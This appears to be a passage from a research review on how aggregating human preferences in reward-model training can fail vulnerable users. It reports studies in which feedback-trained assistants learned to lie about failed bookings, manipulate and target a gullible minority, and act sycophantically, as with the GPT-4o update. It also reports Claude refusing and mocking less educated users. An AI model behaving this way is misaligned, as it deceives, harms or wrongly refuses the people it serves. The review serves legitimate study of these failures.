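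*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the test that Mire and colleagues used, reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect also appears among reward models trained on the same preference data.

If a broad difference in values can persist through tens of thousands of comparisons, ten comparisons about an unusual illness will probably do little to correct a base model that starts with the wrong tendency. The reward model could then give a needed answer a low score even if no annotator voted against it. This is an extrapolation, because Christian and colleagues mostly tested one-word answers and did not study rare needs.

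### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether aggregation causes a loss, researchers would have to change the rule for combining judgments and keep everything else the same. Suppose they wanted to study people with kidney failure. They could recruit enough patients to give reliable results, along with people who do not have the illness, and ask several members of both groups to judge every pair of answers. They would then train reward models from the same base model in three ways:

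- on the majority's choice for each pair
- on individual judgments from the mixed pool
- on patients' judgments alone

Each version would use the same number of judgments. The researchers would then test each version on new prompts. Patients and kidney specialists would already have determined, without using the reward models, which answers to those prompts met the patients' needs.

If the version trained on patients' judgments scored those answers well and the mixed version scored them badly, combining the two groups would be the likely cause. If both scored them badly, the patients' choices might not have expressed the need, or the base model's tendencies might have outweighed those choices. Comparing only the first two versions would not show whether combining the groups was the cause, because both combine everyone's judgments. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the majority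 labels lead to the Copeland rule and the individual judgments to Borda count.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to this design. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings. They combined the ratings in five ways: keeping all of them, taking a majority vote, keeping only unanimous ratings, keeping one person's rating of each answer, and averaging them.

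Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting, so if majority voting lowered toxicity by 10 points, keeping them all would lower it by about 15. But keeping them all also provided more data, which may explain some of the difference: there were 5,475 ratings, compared with at most 1,761 after a majority vote. Comparing majority voting with one person's rating of each answer would avoid most of this problem, since both give one rating per answer. The outcome also measures toxicity for everyone, so it does not show whether the dissenting raters got answers that suited them better.

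Ali and colleagues separately tested the effect of who is recruited by training models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore affected the results even when the method for combining ratings stayed the same. These differences are in percentage points, so they are not directly comparable with the 53%, which is a relative change.

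The existing studies each cover part of the experiment:

| What changes | What should stay the same | Cause being tested | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How judgments are combined | Annotators, base model, number of judgments | Aggregation | Ali and colleagues | Unequal amounts of data; no measure of needs |
| How judgments are combined | Annotators, base model, number of judgments | Aggregation | Muhumuza and colleagues | A classifier, scored mainly against majority labels |
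| Who judges | Base model, method of combining, number of judgments | Recruitment | Ali and colleagues | Broad demographic groups, not vulnerable users |
| Base model | Judgments and training method | Pretraining | Christian and colleagues | Mostly one-word answers about values |

In the two tests of aggregation, Ali and colleagues found that keeping disagreement had a large effect, while Muhumuza and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on accuracy. The studies used different tasks, models and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

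Muhumuza and colleagues suggest testing DICES next. It would suit a first attempt at separating the causes because the same 123 people rated every conversation, so researchers could change the rule for combining ratings without changing who rated which conversations. But DICES has only 350 conversations, which is few for training a reward model. The groups that Oesterling and colleagues compared in it differ by gender, age, education and ethnicity, so an experiment on vulnerable users would need to recruit people by their circumstances.

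## Tests of finished assistants with vulnerable users in view

Some researchers have audited labels and reward models. Others have tested finished assistants to see whether an answer is safe for the particular person who receives it. Most of these tests used invented users, and most used a language model to rate the answers.

### One answer, rated with and without a profile

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro everyday questions about health and money. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions. They kept six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt, dieting and caring for relatives. None of the questions contained personal details.

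The researchers then recruited US residents with a postgraduate degree who reported working in healthcare or financial advice, and had them invent people who might ask these questions. For each theme, the professionals described clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and explained how unsafe advice could hurt them. They also listed 14 facts about each client, including age, income, debt, health, family situation and technical literacy. High-vulnerability clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as isolation, debt and chronic illness. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each theme, or 72 in total.

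OpenAI's o3 rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it. For the context-blind rating, o3 received only the question and the answer. For the context-aware rating, it also received a user's profile and rated the same answer for that user.

| Subject | Assistant | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
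|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

The assistants never received the profiles, so they did not write worse answers for vulnerable users, but their answers suited some people much better than others. The context-blind rating could even be right on average. If 80% of users had low vulnerability, 10% medium and 10% high, GPT-5's health answers would average just over 5.0, close to the 5.08 they scored without a profile.

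One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The assistant recommended eating fewer calories than the body uses, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. Kempermann and colleagues warn that this kind of tracking can trigger a relapse. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions. The answer scored 5 without the profile and no more than 3 with it.

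### Adding facts to the question

Real users often mention something about themselves, and this might make the answers safer. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per theme to rank the 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme to rank them by how likely they would be to mention each one. They combined each set of rankings by Borda count and added the top one, three or five facts to the questions. For example, a question about debt might include only the user's income, then also their debts and savings, and then also their family situation and health.

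With five facts, the average rating for high-vulnerability users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the context-blind rating. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because the two rankings were so similar. Their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so users expected to disclose most of what professionals wanted to know.

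Part of the remaining gap may come from the nine facts that each question left out. A standard list can also miss what matters most for one person. On substance use, the professionals' rankings scored only 0.15 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means all rankings are identical. But missing facts cannot explain the whole gap. Both groups ranked health first or second for questions about dieting, so a question with three facts would already have mentioned the teenager's anorexia. The assistants probably did not always make full use of the facts they were given.

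The rating instructions may also explain some of the gap. They allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. After the researchers added the five most relevant facts, the average gap for highly vulnerable users was 0.71 to 0.89 points in finance and 1.32 to 1.44 in health. The deduction could therefore explain the whole gap in finance but only part of it in health.

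The study's main weakness is that nobody checked o3's ratings against human experts' ratings on a large scale. Kempermann and colleagues refined the instructions by reading the model's reasoning on trial examples, and they caution against relying on the exact numbers. Their finance example shows how debatable a rating can be. A single father who earns $18,000 a year from gig work and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The assistant suggests keeping the money in a savings account while he decides, then building an emergency fund and paying off expensive debt. The researchers call the savings account financially damaging because it pays about 4% while the cards charge more than 20%. At those rates, waiting a month to repay the $3,500 would cost him about $47. They also worry that jargon about bonds and retirement accounts would delay him further. A financial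 adviser might agree that the answer is unsafe, or might see these problems as minor.

### Real conversations about health

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used nearly the same rating instructions on real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the replies, and each conversation took the score of its worst reply. Conversations that scored 3 or less counted as high-risk. Without a profile, the share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

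For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier one. The researchers used another language model to compile these details into a profile, then had Gemini rate the replies again. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of those first rated high-risk were now rated low-risk.

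Ratings of fitness advice changed most. Depending on the country, 28% to 38% of these conversations were rated high-risk without a profile, and 55% to 68% with one. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy weight training to a user who had once had surgery on the small intestine. The rating dropped from 6 to 1 because the exercises could cause a hernia.

The instructions again let the judge take off a point for highly vulnerable users. To see if this caused the drop, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards, which the deduction does not affect. All three moved towards greater risk in all four countries, which is good evidence that the deduction was not the only cause. But the new instructions also told the judge to look for vulnerabilities before scoring, which might lower the ratings whatever the profile contained. The researchers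 could test this by giving the judge an unrelated person's profile.

In the high-risk cases examined, users had usually already disclosed the important fact, either in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT could not always have used facts from earlier conversations, because the histories start in December 2022 and OpenAI did not announce a memory feature until 2024.

Newer versions of ChatGPT were not safer on the context-blind rating. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Among the 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were rated high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. The researchers claim only that risk did not decline, because they cannot fully separate a new model's effect from other changes over time.

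The participants were crowdworkers, and many were young. Once the judge had a profile, conversations from the oldest group were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those from the youngest, but the oldest group started at age 36, so the result is weak evidence about frail or elderly people. The ratings measure risk, and the researchers do not know whether anyone came to harm.

### Worse answers for less educated users

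An assistant can also fail people by changing its answers when it should not. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

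All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when they received no biography. Results on SciQ were more mixed. One experiment kept the biographies as similar as possible apart from education and country, and gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
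|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell sharply when the biography described a less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, including the educated American's, so the extra text may have distracted it.

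Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It would not tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreign users no more often than they did without a biography.

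Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the results. They suspect that RLHF contributes, because annotators who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this explanation.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) extends this research from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers and sensitive topics such as race, religion and politics. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) changed the English in the request instead of describing the user. They made 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the requests' vocabulary and rhetorical quality but did not copy their spelling mistakes. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests.

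### Telling chatbots that the user is a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 chatbots, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, behave more safely when they know that a user is young. One language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 106 scenarios written by clinicians, and a second checked the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When the researchers added a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, the figure fell to 24.9%. These rates are higher than they would be for single conversations, because breaking a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as a failure. The test also does not show whether the age range or the safety instruction helped, because the prompt included both.

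The improvement was uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the extra prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager turned down outside help than when they accepted it. A teenager with nobody else to talk to might well turn down that help.

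Recognising a risk did not ensure a safe reply. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots produced before answering. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not contain a plan for everything the criterion required, and 14% when it contained a complete plan. Some of this difference may arise because the cases with complete plans were easier, but the result fits Kempermann and colleagues' finding that telling an assistant about a vulnerability does not make its answers fully safe.

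The researchers checked their judge more thoroughly than Kempermann and colleagues did. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgments, although most of these were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgments about how well a reply met a criterion, the agreement score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians, but no real teenagers, also reviewed the simulated teenagers for realism.

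### How a representative pool can approve dangerous advice

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella use the example of advice to fast. Fasting carries little risk for a healthy adult, but it can seriously harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

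Suppose that someone asks for a cheap way to lose weight. Answer A recommends fasting for 16 hours a day. Answer B first asks whether the user has a condition that would make fasting dangerous, and gives the plan only if they do not. The following figures are invented. For the 98% of users who can fast safely, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8, because the question is a small nuisance. For the other 2%, A is worth −100 and B is worth 0. The average values are

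$$A: 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-100) = -1.02 \qquad B: 0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0 = +0.78$$

Now suppose that the annotator pool is perfectly representative, so 2% of annotators also have a condition that makes fasting dangerous. If everyone judges accurately, their choices depend on whom they have in mind:

| Whose benefit the annotators consider | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Their own | 98% |
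| A typical user's | 100% |
| The average over everyone who might ask | 0% |
| That of a user in a profile, with profiles drawn at random from all users | 98% |

Annotators with ulcers or eating disorders are outvoted when everyone judges for themselves. But when annotators picture a typical user, even one with an ulcer chooses A, because a typical user does not have an ulcer. In that case, recruiting more annotators with ulcers or giving their choices more weight would make no difference. Kempermann and colleagues put o3 in a similar position when they asked it to rate an answer for a generic user.

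Annotators can choose well without seeing a profile if they consider everyone who might ask. They then realise that a small chance of serious harm outweighs a minor nuisance, and they choose B. A developer could ask them to judge this way, but the annotators would need to know who might be at risk and roughly how common the risk is.

Showing annotators a profile helps only if the reward model receives it too. The model can then learn to prefer B for a user with an ulcer and A for a healthy one. If the developer leaves the profile out of the training data, it becomes hidden context, and A again wins 98% of the comparisons. The finished assistant also needs this information, which it can get from the user's history or by asking.

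### Why these results do not show that pooling is to blame

In Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment, the assistants had no way to know whether they were talking to the teenager recovering from anorexia or to someone else who wanted to lose weight. A better rule for combining annotators' judgments would not have given them that information. It could only have encouraged answers that suit a wider range of people, such as ones that start with a question. Pooled preferences may have taught the assistants to skip such questions, but the experiment did not test this.

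Finished assistants also reflect their initial training on text, the examples they learned from and the instructions they receive in use. Mock and colleagues cut failures by 18 percentage points with a prompt alone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that risk may have risen from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 because newer models refuse less often, keep conversations going for longer or put helpfulness ahead of referring people to a professional. Training on pooled preferences could encourage all of these changes, but so could a deliberate decision by the developer.

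The earlier experiment on reward models varies only the rule for combining judgments. Researchers could extend it by rating the finished assistants' answers with and without user profiles. If pooling partly explains why ratings fall for highly vulnerable users when profiles are included, changing the rule should change the size of that drop.

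## Training on users' own feedback, and what deployed systems show

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. An alternative is to let users rate the answers they receive. Users know their own circumstances, and rare needs come up in real use as often as people have them. The ratings also cost developers almost nothing to collect. But users rate an answer before they see most of its consequences, and someone in difficulty may give a high rating to an answer that makes their situation worse.

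### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such ratings teach an assistant. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and used language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, to play the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 generated situations in four settings:

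- **Therapy-style talk:** users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drug use.
- **Bookings:** users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time.
- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

The researchers trained the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users rarely compare two answers to the same question. In each round, simulated users rated the latest version's answers, and the researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

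At first, harmful behaviour could earn high ratings from every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging harmful wishes, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out risks and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

### How training singled out 2% of users

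In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then split the users into two groups. A minority, whose background details suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and treated the others appropriately. This also happened when the background details did not mention gullibility, so other cues were enough for the assistant to distinguish the groups.

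In the Pell Grant story, low-income students lose out because the reward model has no information about who they are. In this experiment, the conversation contains that information, and each group's ratings shape the answers that the group receives. Some invented approval rates show why a small group still matters:

| Assistant's behaviour | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Overall approval |
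|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

An assistant that could not tell the groups apart would earn far more approval by giving everyone sound advice, so the majority's ratings would protect the minority. Once it can tell them apart, it earns the most approval by treating them differently, however small the minority is. An assistant can therefore learn to recognize minority users and still serve them badly, because the ratings reward what pleases users at that moment.

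Overall approval rises by only 1.2 points in the example, so a developer watching the average might not notice the change. In the experiment, standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not reveal it either, because the assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

Two safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but it could also make the harmful behaviour subtler. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

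### What simulated users can establish

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. They specified both the profiles of the vulnerable 2% and how those users rated answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how many people would give them. Signs of vulnerability may also be fainter in real users than in generated profiles.

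In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) see promise in training with simulated users, citing evidence that language models can reproduce aspects of human thinking. But a model that imitates typical people well could still caricature a person in crisis, because it has fewer examples of people in crisis to learn from.

Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that evaluated how manipulative models are by measuring whether conversations with AI changed participants' beliefs and behaviour.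 The experiments did not test whether user ratings made the models manipulative.

The most direct field evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, replacing their moral judgments or taking over their personal decisions. Flagged conversations of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

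The ratings sometimes fell once the user noticed the harm. Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values, often including regret, scored well below average. But conversations with signs that someone had adopted a false belief scored above average, perhaps because people do not regret a belief they still hold.

These results support Williams and colleagues' assumption that some users reward harmful answers, but they do not show that training on real ratings produces an assistant that targets those users. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

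Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each and kept the one that a standard reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model did not favor disempowering answers, as users appeared to, but it did not reliably penalize them either.

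### User reactions in live products

Developers have found simpler faults in user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of chatbots trained to earn "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. The reactions became more common as training gave them more weight, but the version that gave them the most weight began to end conversations unnecessarily.

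*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, suggests a possible reason. It found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common. A model that predicts these ratings may therefore learn to score farewells highly.

Users also tended to react to the final answer rather than rate clarifying questions, so models trained on their ratings favoured long answers over questions. In the earlier example about fasting, this training would disfavour the answer that begins by asking about the user's health.

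Nie and colleagues concluded that user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. They predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. Their main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The overall aim was still engagement, which is a poor guide to need. An isolated person may keep talking because a chatbot helps, or because they have nobody else.

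### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of a new model version that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Besides flattering people, it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health and encourage over-reliance.

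The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings signal is multiplied by 0.3 before the two are added, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. Raising that multiplier to 0.6, with both signals unchanged, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

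OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a test that added or removed only the user ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The company's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one, and these users seemed to like it. Such a trial is a weak check on a model trained to earn good ratings, because answers that earn them in training will tend to earn them in the trial too.

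Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the problems are hard to measure and user tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its approval process, planned trials with volunteers before some launches and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. In the shorter post, it said it would also weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users personalise ChatGPT more.

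Measuring long-term satisfaction would detect advice that people come to regret. It would be less useful for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, because most of them expressed no regret. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalisation but concedes that a system that learns a person's emotional vulnerabilities could exploit them and gradually change what the person wants.

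### Expert review and later versions of ChatGPT

After the withdrawal, OpenAI relied more on clinicians to decide what makes a good answer in a sensitive conversation. Its guides to such conversations describe both ideal and undesired behaviour, according to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Clinicians then judged answers from different models.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, experts found 39% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in a sample of 677. OpenAI also estimated a 65% improvement in real use compared with the period before the update. The figures are not directly comparable, because the experts judged especially difficult conversations and compared different versions.

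Expert review addresses a weakness of user ratings, since a clinician can mark down an answer that a distressed person would welcome. But it still combines opinions, because someone has to settle cases where clinicians disagree.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described a council on wellbeing, a network of physicians and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

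Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less than a third as sycophantic as its predecessor, and that it had consulted more than 80 additional experts on a new test. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed safety policy in about 99% of answers, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a 1% failure rate would still give a 39% chance of at least one failure in 50 answers, a risk that matters most to people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

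Outside researchers also found progress. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or unhealthy dependence. Neither result shows which training change was responsible.

### What the lawsuits allege

At least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o had been filed by 10 October 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. In a lawsuit filed on 27 October, the parents of a 31-year-old woman allege that the model advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication, and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

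On 14 October, eight US states sued OpenAI separately. The states' central claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

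Oregon followed in November with a complaint alleging that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" sycophantic answers to hook users (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). This goes well beyond OpenAI's account, in which sycophancy was an unintended result of badly balanced rewards.

OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, it attributed any harm to his misuse of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. The update that OpenAI withdrew was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that happened much earlier or later, such as the death of the woman with epilepsy in February 2026. If user ratings contributed to such cases, they did so through other versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to tell whether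 they did.

### How developers say they build rewards

Pooled human comparisons are now one of several training signals. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Sharma and colleagues report that developers also generate training data from such documents, but human feedback still plays a central role.

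| Ingredient | What developers have disclosed | Where people's views are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Nie and colleagues' main reward is a Bradley–Terry model | One score settles disagreements among annotators |
| User ratings | OpenAI used them as a reward in April 2025; Nie and colleagues use them to select examples | People who rate more often count for more |
| Written principles | OpenAI rewards agreement with its Model Spec | The writers settle conflicts in advance |
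| AI graders | Williams and colleagues note that developers train leading models on simulated human feedback | The grader applies one interpretation to everyone |
| Expert review | OpenAI's clinicians write and rate answers | A guide or a vote settles disagreements among experts |
| Automatic checks | Nie and colleagues describe their use for tasks with verifiable answers | Developers choose which tasks to include |

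Automatic checks leave the least room for dispute, because a program either passes a test or fails it, but they are little help with questions such as how to comfort a grieving person. For health, experts can write a checklist for each conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes a set of 5,000 conversations with checklists written by physicians. OpenAI introduced HealthBench as a test, but the same kind of checklist could serve as a reward.

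Written principles can protect a minority better than comparisons do. A rule that the assistant must ask about medical conditions before recommending a fast puts the safety of the 2% above a small nuisance for everyone else. But somebody has to decide that the nuisance is worth it, and whose advice to take on where to draw the line. Those decisions are also a form of aggregation, although a company can publish a rule and let people object to it. Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic April update.

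Testing can also hide disagreements among annotators. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies, then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%, whichever selection they used. On a test that included disputed pairs, accuracy stayed close to 59%. They attribute this to noisy labels and recommend testing on unanimous pairs. Such a test excludes all disputed pairs, including any where an annotator may have disagreed because of a different need.

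Outsiders cannot work out how much pooled preferences still shape a current model just by knowing which training signals were used. OpenAI has not said what its primary reward signal was in April 2025, or how much weight each signal had. A model trained with an AI grader instead of annotators may still reflect pooled judgments, because the grader may have been trained on them. Testing the finished model may not identify the cause either, since a flattering answer could come from user ratings, paid comparisons or a badly written instruction. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, could test a reward model directly, but most outside researchers can test only the finished assistant.

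## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A standard reward model gives each answer one number, whatever signals the developer combines. An answer that everybody finds acceptable can get the same number as one that most people dislike and a few people badly need. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so it can represent this difference. But the developer still needs a rule for choosing between answers, and a cautious rule does not necessarily protect a minority.

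### How distributional preference learning works

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in the paper that linked reward models to Borda count. The method uses the same anonymous comparisons as a standard reward model, but estimates how an answer's value varies with the hidden context.

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each answer *a* a mean *μ*(*a*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*a*), which together define a bell curve of possible scores. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers *a* to *b* is the chance that a random score from *a*'s curve is higher than a random score from *b*'s. The gap between two such scores also follows a bell curve, so the loss for a comparison that *a* won is

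$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

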